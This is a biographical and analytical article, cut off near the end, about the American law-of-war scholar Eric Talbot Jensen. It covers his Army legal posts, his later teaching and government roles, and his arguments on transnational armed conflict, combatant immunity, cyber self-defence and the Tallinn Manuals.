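# Eric Talbot Jensen: career and main works

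## Who is Eric Talbot Jensen, and what did he do as an Army lawyer?

Eric Talbot Jensen is an American specialist in the law of armed conflict who holds the Robert W. Barker chair at Brigham Young University (BYU) Law School in Provo, Utah. He served in the US Army for twenty years, mostly as a lawyer, and spent much of his Army career teaching and advising commanders on the same rules that his articles interpret.

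The law of armed conflict (LOAC), also called international humanitarian law or the law of war, is the set of international rules on how states and armed groups may fight. It is separate from the law on whether a state may go to war. Its central treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded, prisoners of war and civilians. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, codifies many of the rules on attacks. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but it accepts the core of the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions as custom that binds every state.

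Distinction requires fighters to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military objectives, and to aim attacks only at the latter. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids commanders to launch an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule on precautions, in Article 57 of the Protocol, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, to warn civilians where circumstances permit, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

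Suppose a mortar crew is shelling a base from a yard beside an occupied block of flats, and the base commander wants to bomb the yard. The mortar and its crew are a lawful target once someone has confirmed that they are there. The commander must then estimate how many residents the bomb would probably kill or injure and weigh that against the value of silencing the mortar. The strike is unlawful if the expected harm is excessive. Even if it isn't, the commander must ask whether a smaller weapon, another angle of attack or an hour's delay would spare the residents and still silence the mortar. Lives and military advantage have no common unit, so two careful officers can disagree about whether the expected harm is excessive.

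### The lawyer on the commander's staff

A judge advocate is a military officer who serves as a lawyer for the armed forces. Much of the work, such as criminal trials (courts-martial), contracts and soldiers' wills, would be familiar to a civilian lawyer. "Operational" advice concerns the planning and conduct of military operations, and is fairly new as an organised speciality. Borch's *CLAMO' at 25* traces the Army's Center for Law and Military Operations to judge advocates' experience in the 1983 invasion of Grenada. The Secretary of the Army established the centre in December 1988 to collect legal lessons from operations and turn them into training.

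A lawyer on a commander's staff advises the commander, who makes the decisions. In targeting, the lawyer works through the questions of the mortar example with the officers who plan the strike. In detention, the lawyer helps determine whether a captured person is a prisoner of war, a civilian who threatens security, or an ordinary criminal, because the rules on treatment, trial and release depend on that status. Lawyers also help draft the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may use force, and teach them to the troops. Commanders can include policy as well as law in these rules, so they are often stricter than LOAC, but they may never be looser. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Third Infantry Division counted thorough training on the rules, and the cards that summarised them, among its legal successes.

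Chris Jenks, who later wrote several works with Jensen, held such a job in Mosul, Iraq, in 2004. According to SMU's *Law Prof. Chris Jenks*, he was chief legal adviser to a brigade of more than 4,000 soldiers and gave targeting advice on artillery, air support and direct-fire weapons during engagements in a city of two million. He also advised on investigations and prosecuted crimes, including detainee abuse.

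In Iraq and Afghanistan, commanders also gave their lawyers the task of rebuilding courts and legal systems. According to the Center for Law and Military Operations' *Rule of Law Handbook*, to which Jensen contributed, reports from the field repeatedly describe commanders turning to their legal staff for this work. Jensen and Pomeroy (2009) add in *Afghanistan Legal Lessons Learned* that commanders expect judge advocates to be competent and innovative at it.

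### Degrees and first posts, 1989–2004

Most of the public record of Jensen's service comes from Jensen himself. His CV lists dated posts from 1995 onwards, and an older version has the same Army entries in the same words. Three biographies, BYU Law's *Eric T. Jensen*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Eric Talbot Jensen* and the Lieber Institute's *Prof Eric Talbot Jensen*, share whole sentences. The court's version, for a 2022 conference, still describes him as "recently returned" from a Defense Department post that ended in 2017. The biographies agree with the CV but don't independently confirm it.

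Better evidence comes from two journals that printed his rank and post while he was in uniform. *The International Law of Environmental Warfare* (Jensen, 2005) opens with a biographical note, and The Army Lawyer (2007), a monthly that the Army's law school publishes for judge advocates, has shorter ones. Jensen presumably supplied the wording of these too, but colleagues and superiors could see any mistake at the time, and the Army itself published the second journal.

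Jensen took a degree in international relations at BYU in 1989 and a law degree at the University of Notre Dame in 1994. Around this time he also served as an officer in the cavalry, the branch that scouts and fights from armoured vehicles. BYU Law and the appeals court mention this service briefly, without a date, unit or rank. Both versions of his CV and the 2005 note omit it, so its dates are unknown. His twenty years of service ended in 2009, so they must have begun in about 1989. An American law degree normally takes three years, so he could have spent about two years in the cavalry before law school, provided the twenty years include his time as a law student. *Eric Talbot Jensen*, a short biography from the publisher Greg Kofford Books, assigns all twenty years to the Army's legal corps, which cannot be right because he took his law degree in 1994 and was teaching at Fordham Law School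 in 2009.

His first listed post as a lawyer was at Fort Richardson, Alaska, in 1995 and 1996, where he advised commanders on criminal law and, by his own count, prosecuted more than twenty courts-martial. In 1996 he went to Tuzla, Bosnia, as operational law attorney for Task Force Eagle, the American-led part of the NATO force that policed the peace after the Bosnian war. In 1997 he was command judge advocate of Task Force Able Sentry in Skopje, Macedonia, the American contingent of a United Nations force that watched the country's borders to keep the wars in Yugoslavia from spreading. He returned to Task Force Eagle in 1998 as its chief of military law. In his CV, Jensen describes his clients in Skopje as both US and UN forces, but his job title in the 2005 note and the wording of the biographies fit a narrower role as adviser to the Americans.

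Missions like these make it unclear which legal rules a lawyer should teach the soldiers, a question Jensen returned to a decade later. Peacekeepers carry weapons and may have to use them, but they are often not a party to any armed conflict, and the Geneva Conventions mostly apply only where there is one.

From 1998 to 2000, Jensen trained units bound for Bosnia and Kosovo in the law of armed conflict (LOAC) at Hohenfels, an Army training area in Germany. His CV is the only source for this posting. He then studied for a year at The Judge Advocate General's School in Charlottesville, Virginia, earned a master's degree in military law there in 2001, and stayed to teach until 2004. He taught international law, rules of engagement, LOAC and cyber operations to lawyers and commanders from all the services. He also edited the school's *Operational Law Handbook*, a working guide for lawyers in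 the field, and began to publish in law reviews, at first on computer attacks and self-defence, as in *Computer Attacks on Critical National Infrastructure* (Jensen, 2002).

### Baghdad, 2004–2005

Jensen went to Iraq as a major and as deputy staff judge advocate, the second-ranking lawyer, of the 1st Cavalry Division. The division had moved to Iraq in 2004, in the first large rotation of American troops after the invasion, and formed the core of Task Force Baghdad, which was responsible for the capital and its surroundings. According to his CV, he advised the commanders and staffs of over 25,000 soldiers on legal matters, and supervised and trained more than seventy attorneys, paralegals and support staff. The 2005 note confirms his post, location and rank. The two figures come only from Jensen, though they are plausible for a division with extra brigades attached.

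There is little public detail on what he personally advised, but *Lawyer has the Back of Commanders on the Front*, a news story by an Army public affairs sergeant (Bruns, 2005), describes the work of one of the division's lawyers at the time. The division sent Captain Jason Carter, a city attorney from Arkansas in civilian life, into Fallujah with a cavalry battalion that helped lead the assault on the city. Carter advised on the choice of weapons and on who counted as hostile. Insurgents there waved white flags and then opened fire, and they booby-trapped the bodies of the dead. Both tactics made the rule of distinction harder to follow. Soldiers may not attack anyone who is really surrendering, and each false surrender makes them less willing to believe the next one. The commanders also expected that some civilians had stayed despite leaflets telling them to leave. Bruns wrote for an Army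 audience and quotes nobody outside the Army, so the story is good evidence of the kind of question that reached a lawyer but not of how well the advice worked.

The legal staff also had to think about Iraq's courts. In its *Legal Lessons Learned from Afghanistan and Iraq*, which covers the year to June 2004, the Center for Law and Military Operations told judge advocates to be ready to advise on judicial reform without detailed guidance from above, and to draw up their own plans.

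Jensen's article on environmental warfare appeared in January 2005, while he was in Baghdad. He wrote that existing law prohibits environmental damage in war only if it is widespread, long-term and severe, a threshold so high that scholars still disputed whether Iraq had reached it in the 1991 Gulf War. He proposed to keep that test for "passive" damage, the by-product of ordinary fighting. "Active" environmental warfare, which uses the environment as a weapon, for instance by releasing a river onto an army, would be unlawful in itself unless the harm was trivial, and military necessity would be no excuse. He wanted a new convention to establish the distinction. The article carries the usual disclaimer that the views were his own and not the Army's, but he was a serving major asking for a tighter rule than the one the Army had to follow.

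### The International Law Branch, 2006–2009

After Baghdad, Jensen took a second master's degree in law, at Yale, in 2006. His next listed Army post was in Washington, where he was chief of international law in the Office of The Judge Advocate General, the Army's senior lawyer, from 2006 to 2009. The Army Lawyer confirms the post, his promotion to lieutenant colonel and the Yale degree.

The branch advised The Judge Advocate General, the Army Staff and judge advocates around the world. It worked on status-of-forces agreements, the treaties that set the legal status of troops stationed in another country. These cover, among other things, foreign criminal jurisdiction, which is whether the host country or the United States may try a soldier who commits a crime there. The branch also dealt with international courts and tribunals, the law of war and national security law.

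Some of this work was office procedure, which Jensen also wrote about. In The Army Lawyer, he, Colonel James Schoettler and Tyler Davidson explained a revised regulation on agreements with foreign bodies. In one of their examples, a base commander abroad wants to agree with the local fire department on how the two will work together in a fire. If the arrangement only carries out commitments the United States has already made, it doesn't need several levels of approval. If it creates new obligations or costs, it is an international agreement and needs approval from a higher authority. Because commanders might misjudge which kind of arrangement they had, the new regulation required a legal opinion before talks began. The old one had not required a lawyer's concurrence until the text was ready to be initialled. For agreements on sensitive matters, Jensen's office did a second review and passed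 the request up to the Army's General Counsel.

In the same issue, Jensen wrote about the larger questions of those years, which concerned prisoners in what the US government called the Global War on Terrorism. He wrote with Dick Jackson, a retired judge advocate who advised the Army on law of war matters, and Robert Matsuishi, a law student. Their article, *The Law of War after the DTA, Hamdan and the MCA*, grew out of a talk Jensen gave in New York in October 2006.

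Jackson, Jensen and Matsuishi's paper starts from a gap in the Geneva Conventions. Common Article 2, which appears in all four conventions, applies the full treaties to conflicts between states. Common Article 3 guarantees a minimum of humane treatment, including freedom from torture and the right to a proper court, in conflicts "not of an international character". In February 2002 President George W. Bush determined that neither article covered the conflict with al-Qaeda. Article 2 did not apply because al-Qaeda was not a state. In the government's view, Article 3 did not apply either, because the fighting crossed borders and was therefore international. They called the result a "no law zone".

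The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* in 2006. The Court held that "international" here means between nations. Any armed conflict that is not between nations is therefore "not of an international character", however many borders it crosses, and Article 3 applies. The three authors concluded that every person on the battlefield now had a legal guarantee of humane treatment.

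They also welcomed most of what Congress had done. The Detainee Treatment Act of 2005 (the DTA) banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in the physical control of the US government. Since 1997 every violation of Article 3 had been a war crime under American law, but the Military Commissions Act of 2006 (the MCA) limited this to serious violations, such as murder, mutilation and torture. In their view, this change matched the Geneva Conventions, though a human rights lawyer might see it as a retreat. The Conventions require prosecution only for "grave breaches" and leave states to suppress lesser violations by other means, which for the Army could mean retraining or non-judicial punishment.

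Their article is less convincing on the Army's own record. It argues that the Deputy Secretary of Defense did not need to order all units in July 2006 to verify that they complied with Article 3, because the military had consistently applied that standard as a matter of law and policy. A 1998 directive gives some support to this claim about written policy, since it already told the forces to follow the law of war in all armed conflicts. But American soldiers had abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad, in 2003, and Jenks had cases of detainee abuse to prosecute in Mosul.

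The last part of the article relates to the question Jensen had faced as a trainer in Germany. The 1998 directive had required forces only to respect the "principles and spirit" of the law of war in operations short of armed conflict. Its May 2006 replacement required them to comply with the law of war in all armed conflicts "and in all other military operations". The authors advised judge advocates to assume that the conditions for the full law of war between states were met, to apply it broadly, and to go to higher headquarters if an exception seemed necessary. Soldiers could then train to a single standard, however lawyers later classified the conflict.

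## What has he done since leaving the Army, and what is his role now?

Jensen went straight from the Army into teaching, becoming a visiting assistant professor at Fordham Law School in New York in 2009. American law schools often give this temporary rank to people who want to move from practice into academia. He taught public international law, national security law, LOAC, and international criminal law and procedure there for two years. He also began to speak regularly on cyber operations and the detention of terrorism suspects, the subjects of much of his writing in those years.

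### Brigham Young University

BYU hired him in 2011, and he was a full professor by the 2017–18 academic year, according to BYU Law Review's *BYU Law School Faculty Listing* (2018). Before that he was an associate professor, according to *Eric Jensen*, his author page on the national security law blog Just Security.

His Barker post is an endowed professorship, not a chair. BYU Law's *Chairs & Professorships* lists seven chairs separately and names the late Richard G. Wilkins as an earlier holder of the Barker professorship. Gifts from alumni and friends pay for both kinds of position. The school has also used the Barker money for shorter awards. Jennejohn (2025), a BYU colleague, lists the professorship on a CV as salary support and a research grant for one academic year, 2017.

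The date of Jensen's own appointment is uncertain. His CV from spring 2020 lists him only as "Professor of Law", as does the author's note to *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020), which he finished late that year. A Texas Tech University biography, apparently from fall 2024, includes the Barker title, so he probably received it between the end of 2020 and fall 2024. The appeals court's outdated biography from 2022 omits it.

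At BYU he teaches public international law, criminal law, national security law and the law of armed conflict. BYU Law also lists him as teaching an internet law colloquium and an introduction to American law. According to his CV, he has won the school's award for the best teacher of second- and third-year students six times, first in 2011–12, his first year there, and most recently in 2021–22. Alumni gave him their teaching award in 2016 and 2021.

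Some of his younger collaborators started as his assistants. In the 2020 article on autonomy, Jensen thanks Summer Crockett and Carolyn Sharp for research help. He also wrote a blog post with Crockett on whether the law of armed conflict permits deepfakes, and another with Sharp on whether commentaries by non-state experts make law or only suggest it.

Jensen is also an adjunct professor at the University of Texas, where the law school lists him for a course on the international law of cyber conflict in spring 2027. The school gives no starting date for the post, and his CV, which runs to September 2025, omits it. The biography on the Texas page describes him as still writing a casebook on the law of armed conflict that came out in 2012, so Texas may have first listed him around 2010 or 2011, or may have reused an old biography.

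### The Gotovina appeal

Jensen's CV lists two cases in 2011 in which he was an expert consultant, one for the defence and one for the prosecution. The prosecution case, *United States v. Omer Abdi Mohamed*, was a Minnesota case about recruiting men to fight in Somalia. The defence case, *Prosecutor v. Gotovina*, was much more important for the law on artillery. Ante Gotovina was a Croatian general who commanded troops in Operation Storm, the August 1995 offensive that retook the Krajina region from Croatian Serb forces. In April 2011 the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia sentenced him to twenty-four years in prison, and he appealed.

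The main issue in the appeal was how to tell lawful from unlawful shelling when there are military targets inside a town. Artillery shells scatter, so a hit on a house doesn't prove that the gunners aimed at it. The trial judges counted a shell as aimed at a military target if it landed within 200 metres of one, and treated impacts further away as evidence of an unlawful attack. From this and other evidence, such as Gotovina's order to put the towns under artillery fire, they found that his forces had unlawfully attacked Knin and three other towns. In November 2012 all five appeal judges agreed that the trial judges had not justified the 200-metre figure from the evidence, but they split three to two on the consequence. The majority held that the remaining evidence could not prove unlawful attacks, that without such attacks the finding of a criminal plan to drive out the Serb population could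 not stand, and that Gotovina and his co-accused Mladen Markač must go free. The dissenters thought the other evidence was strong enough without the 200-metre rule. The majority did not set a different distance, so the judgment gives commanders little guidance on how much inaccuracy the law will tolerate.

The CV doesn't describe what Jensen contributed, and there is no way to tell whether his contribution affected the outcome. He kept working on the question, giving a paper in Bruges in 2015 on when imprecise shelling of urban areas becomes indiscriminate. In April 2019 he spoke about it to the chambers of the International Criminal Court, whose judges may have to decide it.

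### Special Counsel at the Pentagon, 2016–2017

Jensen took a year away from BYU to serve as Special Counsel to the General Counsel of the Defense Department. A special counsel in this sense is an adviser in the office of the department's chief lawyer, not an independent prosecutor like the Justice Department's special counsels.

The president appoints the General Counsel, subject to Senate confirmation. The office advises the Secretary of Defense, sets the department's position on legal questions that affect all the services, and issues its *Law of War Manual*. Its work is therefore more general than Jensen's work in Baghdad. Its lawyers must work out how the department interprets a rule in every theatre and, with lawyers from other departments, whether American law allows the president to use force in a particular theatre at all.

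Other law professors have held the same post. NYU Law's *Ryan Goodman to serve in Department of Defense Office of General Counsel* (2015) announced that Goodman, a co-founder of Just Security, would start on 1 September 2015 and work mainly on national security law and the law of armed conflict. Laura Dickinson of George Washington University and Chris Jenks have also served as Special Counsel. The arrangement gives the department an outside specialist, and the professor returns to teaching with some knowledge of how the government reaches its legal positions.

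Within about two years, the department took advice from professors on both sides of an ongoing dispute about targeting. In February 2013, Jensen and Jenks had joined Geoffrey Corn and Laurie Blank in publishing a reply to Goodman, who had argued that the law sometimes requires soldiers to capture an enemy fighter instead of killing him.

Neither Jensen's CV nor his biography at Lawfare, another national security law site, gives the months of his service. If Goodman stayed for one academic year, Jensen probably succeeded him in the summer of 2016. Jennifer O'Connor, an appointee of President Barack Obama, was General Counsel from mid-2016 until Donald Trump became president on 20 January 2017. Acting general counsels then ran the office until the Senate confirmed Paul Ney in 2018. A one-year term from 2016 to 2017 would almost certainly have included the change of administration, so Jensen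 probably served under appointees of both parties.

The public record describes his advice only in general terms. He says he assisted on "a wide range of issues including both international and domestic law". The department took several important legal positions in this period. O'Connor gave a speech in November 2016 on how the law of targeting applies to current conflicts, the department revised its *Law of War Manual* in December, and in April 2017 American missiles hit a Syrian air base after a chemical attack. Jensen had already discussed the *Manual* in public, in a blog post in July 2015 and at a symposium in February 2016. None of this shows that he worked on the speech, the revision or the strike, or that the department's positions that year were his own.

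### The Lieber Institute

In the same period Jensen began working with the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point. The academy created it in 2016 under its Center for the Rule of Law, according to the West Point Association of Graduates' *Lieber Institute for Law & Land Warfare*. It is named after Francis Lieber, the main drafter of the orders the Union army issued in 1863, during the American Civil War, on how its soldiers must fight. Those orders, known as the Lieber Code, covered the protection of civilians, the humane treatment of prisoners regardless of race, and the limits of military necessity. The Code bound only Union forces, but other countries copied it, and it became a basis for the Hague Regulations and the Geneva Conventions.

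The Lieber Institute says it aims to keep LOAC relevant to present-day warfare, at a time when states disagree about what many of the rules mean. It publishes a blog, Articles of War, and a series of books with Oxford University Press. Each year it appoints a Lieber Scholar, who chooses the subject of an invitation-only autumn workshop for military and academic specialists. West Point cadets can attend, and the contributors' chapters then become a book. The subject in 2023 was the protection of civilians, Captain Margaret Kotlik, one of the organisers, told DVIDS, the US military's news service.

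Jensen was the Lieber Scholar for 2017 and says he was the first. The Lieber Institute confirms the year, and his claim to be the first is plausible because the institute had opened only in 2016. The workshop that autumn was on emerging technologies and led to a volume he edited with Ronald Alcala in 2019. The Scholar chooses the problem that the government and academic lawyers at the workshop discuss, so the post gave Jensen more influence than an ordinary speaker has.

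His second role there is less certain, because only his own CV lists him as a senior fellow since 2016. The Institute's page on him mentions no fellowship and calls him "2017 Lieber Scholar" and "Guest Author". This doesn't contradict the CV, since the page is an author's page for the blog and its biography is old. The "Guest Author" label doesn't prove a fellowship either, because Lieber Institute's *Prof Chris Jenks* has the same label, with a notice that writing for the blog does not imply any affiliation.

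There is better evidence that he has stayed active there. He spoke at the annual workshops in 2022 and 2024 and has written for Articles of War since 2020. On 2 March 2022, less than a week after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he published a post on the defending side's legal obligations.

### Teaching foreign officers and officials

Jensen has also taught LOAC to other countries' armed forces for almost twenty years, mostly through the Defense Institute of International Legal Studies, a Defense Department school that runs courses for foreign officers and civilian officials, both in the United States and in their own countries. His CV lists more than thirty of its workshops between 2007 and 2025. He started while still in the Army, teaching peacekeeping in Honduras and Azerbaijan and human rights in Argentina.

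After 2010 both his teaching and his writing moved towards terrorism and cyber operations. In September 2011 he taught both subjects to officials from eight eastern European countries in Macedonia, where he had served fourteen years earlier as a military lawyer with the UN force. He went back in 2013. He taught in or for Mongolia several times between 2018 and 2023, and lectured to Taiwanese government and military leaders on cyber operations and the law of armed conflict in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The larger courses have participants from many countries, and one in May 2023 had participants from thirty-five.

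He has also taught for the UN's training institute, including a course for Pakistan's foreign ministry in 2021, and at International Committee of the Red Cross workshops in South Korea and China in 2012, so his students include officials from states that disagree with the United States about parts of the law.

This work may affect practice more directly than his articles do, since the people he teaches draft orders and advise ministers. But the evidence for its extent comes from Jensen's own list, which records the number of countries but not the number of participants, or whether anyone's conduct changed afterwards. Even an officer who learns the rule on proportionality in a few days of instruction may have superiors who don't want to hear about it.

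### His position in late 2026

Jensen remains at BYU as the Barker professor. His CV also lists him as president, since 2022, of the American branch of the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War. The Brussels-based society brings together military lawyers, academics and officials from many countries. His CV is the only source for the presidency.

He also sat on the executive council of the American Society of International Law from 2019 to 2022, and earlier chaired its Lieber Society, an interest group on LOAC that is separate from the institute at West Point. He joined the board of International Law Studies, the US Naval War College's journal, which has published six of the articles on his CV, including the 2020 article on autonomy. The CV gives no date for the appointment, so it is unclear how many of the six came before it.

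His newest research concerns how wars end. In BYU News' *Office Hours* feature, Jensen describes a project with students to classify aspects of the peace negotiations held since the Second World War. He credits the idea to "Peacemakers Needed", a 2023 address by Russell M. Nelson, then president of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which owns BYU. He was already interested in the subject in December 2021, when he wrote for Articles of War on *jus post bellum*, the law that governs the end of a war and its aftermath. In September 2025 he gave a talk on whether international courts and tribunals can help to make peace.

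A collection of this kind could show, for example, whether settlements that provide for war crimes trials last longer than those that grant amnesties. The comparison would be difficult because the parties often choose an amnesty when the fighting is hardest to stop, so a settlement's later collapse might have more to do with the war than with the amnesty. Jensen's CV lists no publication from the project so far.

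## What has he argued about counter-terrorism, cyber operations and obeying the law in war?

Many of Jensen's articles concern situations that the drafters of the 1949 Geneva Conventions did not plan for, such as a war against a terrorist network or a computer attack on a power grid. He usually argues that existing law should be extended to cover them.

### A war that fitted neither category

His work on terrorism starts from the gap the Bush administration claimed to find between Common Articles 2 and 3. *Hamdan* closed that gap for prisoners, but Article 3 covers only people who are out of the fighting. It doesn't settle which members of al-Qaeda a pilot may bomb, or how many bystanders the pilot may put at risk.

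Geoffrey Corn, a retired Army lawyer, proposed a hybrid category of armed conflict in *Hamdan, Lebanon, and the Regulation of Hostilities* (2007). Jensen, still a serving officer, then joined him in developing the idea of "transnational armed conflict", which means fighting between a state and a non-state group outside the state's territory. With other authors, the two have also written a casebook, *The Law of Armed Conflict: An Operational Approach*, and a textbook, *National Security Law: Principles and Policy*.

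In *Untying the Gordian Knot*, Corn and Jensen (2008) propose a test for when the law of war applies, based on the orders that governments give their troops. Under conduct-based rules of engagement, soldiers may fire only at someone who does something threatening, such as a driver who accelerates towards a checkpoint. Under status-based rules, they may attack any member of a group that their government has declared hostile, even one who is asleep. Corn and Jensen argue that a government which adopts status-based rules is using the powers of war and must therefore accept the law of war. By this test, the law of war would apply to the hunt for al-Qaeda wherever it took place, but not to a peacekeeping mission whose troops could shoot only in self-defence.

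American forces already had instructions to follow the law of war in all operations, but a government can withdraw a policy more easily than a legal duty. A practical weakness of the test is that governments usually keep their rules of engagement secret, so a foreign court may be unable to tell whether the law of war applies.

In *Transnational Armed Conflict*, Corn and Jensen (2009) proposed that the rules for these conflicts begin with military necessity, the targeting rules of distinction and proportionality, and humane treatment. Necessity lets a state do what it must to make the enemy submit, including holding captured fighters as long as they are likely to return to the fight. The Bush administration had used the principle to claim almost unlimited authority. Corn and Jensen pointed to the Army's own field manual, under which necessity justifies only measures that international law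 does not forbid.

Targeting was harder because al-Qaeda had no uniforms and only a loose structure. Corn and Jensen borrowed the term "fighters" from a 2006 manual on civil wars. Troops could attack fighters because of their links to the group and support for it, not only while they were shooting. In judging proportionality, a commander would count harm to everyone except fighters as civilian harm. Mistaking a civilian for a fighter therefore exposes that person to attack and also removes them from the count.

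Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war, objected at a workshop in July 2008 that nobody had a workable method for deciding which principles apply to such a conflict. Corn and Jensen replied that the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had already shown how to do this in the 1995 *Tadić* case, when it held that core rules for wars between states had gradually come to apply to civil wars as custom. Dinstein was a co-author of the 2006 manual, which built on *Tadić*. But custom grows out of what states do and accept as law, and in 2008 few states had accepted a third category of conflict. Corn and Jensen admitted that the category was a proposal for what the law should become, though they thought its core principles were close to existing law.

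In *Transnational Self-Defense*, Dehn raises the more serious problem that many terrorist attacks, and many military responses to them, do not take place in an armed conflict. He would regulate them with norms based on human rights. Human rights law generally lets a state kill only when necessary to stop an imminent threat to life. Some critics say Corn and Jensen legitimise such wars, but the two reply that governments will send their armed forces after terrorists anyway, and that the limits of the law of war should apply when they do.

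That is a good answer if the alternative is a campaign without rules, but a weaker one if the alternative is ordinary policing. Calling a police operation a war makes more killing lawful, and the government decides when to do so by writing its own rules of engagement. Since September 2025 American forces have attacked boats that the government says carry drugs, and the Trump administration has told Congress that the country is in an armed conflict with the cartels. If the 2008 test is read literally, the law of war would apply as soon as commanders had orders to sink the boats on sight. The crews would become targets because of their cartel membership, whereas a coast guard would normally have to try to arrest them.

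The US government accepted much of the substance without the new category. It came to treat the conflict with al-Qaeda as non-international, and in 2010 Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said American strikes must comply with distinction and proportionality. By 2012 Jensen thought the division into two categories was no longer useful. *Applying a Sovereign Agency Theory of the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2012) returns to the older idea that soldiers have privileges and duties because they act as agents of a sovereign state. On that reasoning, a soldier's duties would depend on who sent the soldier and no longer on the kind of enemy.

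### Rewards for partial compliance

The proposal for transnational armed conflict is meant to bind states. A few years earlier, in *Combatant Status* (Jensen, 2005), Jensen had asked what might persuade irregular fighters to obey the law. The paper, which won a prize from the American Society of International Law's Lieber Society, opens with reports from Iraq in April 2004, including one describing how militiamen could take off their black uniforms and blend into a crowd of pilgrims.

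A soldier who kills an enemy soldier in battle has not committed murder, because combatants have immunity from prosecution for lawful acts of war. Under the Third Geneva Convention, members of a militia generally get this immunity only if the group has a responsible commander, wears a distinctive sign, carries its arms openly and obeys the laws of war. A militia that meets three of these conditions gets no more immunity than one that meets none. If a militia already fails one of the other conditions, its members have little legal reason to wear a uniform, and fighting without one gives them a tactical advantage.

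Jensen proposed a scale of privileges for fighters who comply in part, above all by making themselves distinguishable from civilians:

- The state could not prosecute them for political speech or for belonging to the movement.
- It could not carry out their punishment until the conflict was over.
- It would offer them parole, with immunity for weapons offences that killed or injured nobody.
- Courts would treat their compliance as a reason for a lighter sentence.
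- They could not receive the death penalty.
- If their movement later gained full combatant status, their immunity would also cover earlier lawful acts of war.

Additional Protocol I had instead relaxed the conditions themselves. An essay from the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America argues that this undermines the distinction between combatants and civilians, because irregulars can claim a combatant's protection at one moment and a civilian's at the next. Jensen also thought the Protocol's provisions counterproductive. His scheme partly avoids the essay's objection, since full immunity would still require full compliance.

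It is less clear that the incentive would work. Fighters would be rewarded only after capture, while wearing a uniform would make them easier to kill immediately. A lighter sentence is a weak reason to take that risk against an army with aircraft and drones. The offer might appeal more to a movement that holds territory and wants recognition as a future government. States would also have to promise leniency to people they regard as criminals, often while still fighting them.

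The question remains open. Corn (2011), in *Thinking the Unthinkable*, asked whether it was time to offer non-state fighters combatant immunity itself. More recently, Chehtman has argued that the law treats enemies unequally by giving only some of them combatant status, and that this status is best understood as immunity from prosecution, not a right to fight.

### Computer attacks and self-defence

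Jensen's early work on computer attacks concerns the law on when a state may use force at all. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other but preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. On that view, a state can suffer an unlawful use of force and still have no right to respond with force. The United States has long rejected the distinction.

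In 2002 Jensen proposed treating any computer attack on a country's critical infrastructure, from any source, as a use of force. The country could then defend itself proportionately, before the attack arrived if necessary, even if the attack did not qualify as an "armed attack".

When *Computer Attacks on Critical National Infrastructure* appeared, many military lawyers had the same worry. *Self-Defense against Computer Network Attack*, a chapter in a Naval War College volume, points out that an attacker can strike without warning, from anywhere, with a few keystrokes. Losing air traffic control, electricity or banking could hurt a country as much as bombs. A rule based on the target is quicker to apply, because a power grid's operators may know it is under attack long before they can measure the damage. Qureshi (2019) lists this target-based approach among several competing tests. An instrument-based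 test instead depends on whether the attacker used something comparable to a conventional weapon.

Hoisington's *Cyberwarfare and the Use of Force* (2009) cites Jensen's article and similarly argues that the law should protect states that respond in good faith to a computer attack, especially one on critical infrastructure.

Jensen's rule covers too much. In *Cyber Operations in International Law*, Schmitt describes events in Estonia in April and May 2007, after its government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. Riots broke out, and attackers then hit government and commercial computer systems. The attacks disrupted banks but killed nobody, and Estonia could not prove that the Russian government had ordered them. Under Jensen's rule, Estonia could have claimed a right to respond with force against an attacker it could not identify with certainty. His requirement of proportion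 would have limited the response but would not have helped Estonia find the right target.

Aldrich warned that if the United States uses a definition of force to decide when it may defend itself, other countries can use the same definition to justify defending themselves against American operations. The obvious example is Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges in about 2010 and that journalists traced to the United States and Israel. If Iran's nuclear plants are critical infrastructure, Jensen's broad rule would have given Iran a right to respond with force.

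### The Tallinn Manuals

After the attacks on Estonia, NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn asked a group of lawyers and technical specialists to work out how existing law applies to computer operations. Michael Schmitt, an American law professor and former Air Force lawyer, directed the project. The whole group had to agree on each numbered rule, and the experts added commentaries recording their disagreements about the details. The first manual, published in 2013, has 95 rules, mainly on the use of force and the law of armed conflict. The second, published in 2017, has 154 rules and adds the law of peacetime, when almost all hostile cyber operations take place. Officials from more than fifty states commented on drafts of the second manual at meetings held by the Dutch government.

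Jensen was a member of both expert groups and was also "legal group facilitator" for the first manual. BYU Law uses the same phrase. Neither source explains what the job involved, and nobody outside the groups can tell which rules he shaped.

The experts used a different test for the use of force from the one he had proposed in 2002. They asked whether a cyber operation's scale and effects were comparable to those of a physical use of force. An attack that makes a power station explode would count as a use of force, but one that closes a bank's website for an afternoon probably would not. This test avoids the most extreme results of the 2002 rule, but the victim has to estimate the harm before deciding how to respond.

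The manuals are not binding, because states make international law, through treaties and practice they accept as law, and the experts took part as private individuals. Schmitt writes in *Law of Cyber Warfare* that states, non-governmental organisations and academics have generally received the first manual's rules well, though he directed the project and is not a neutral judge. The books are useful mainly because government lawyers need a starting point, and few states had published detailed positions of their own. Some governments have since rejected particular rules. The second manual says that a cyber operation can break international law merely by violating another state's sovereignty, but Britain's attorney general denied this in 2018.

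### A duty to stop attacks from one's own territory

The second manual also includes a "due diligence" rule. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other states. The rule applies this principle to cyber operations, so a government that learns of a seriously harmful operation from servers in its country must take feasible steps to stop it.

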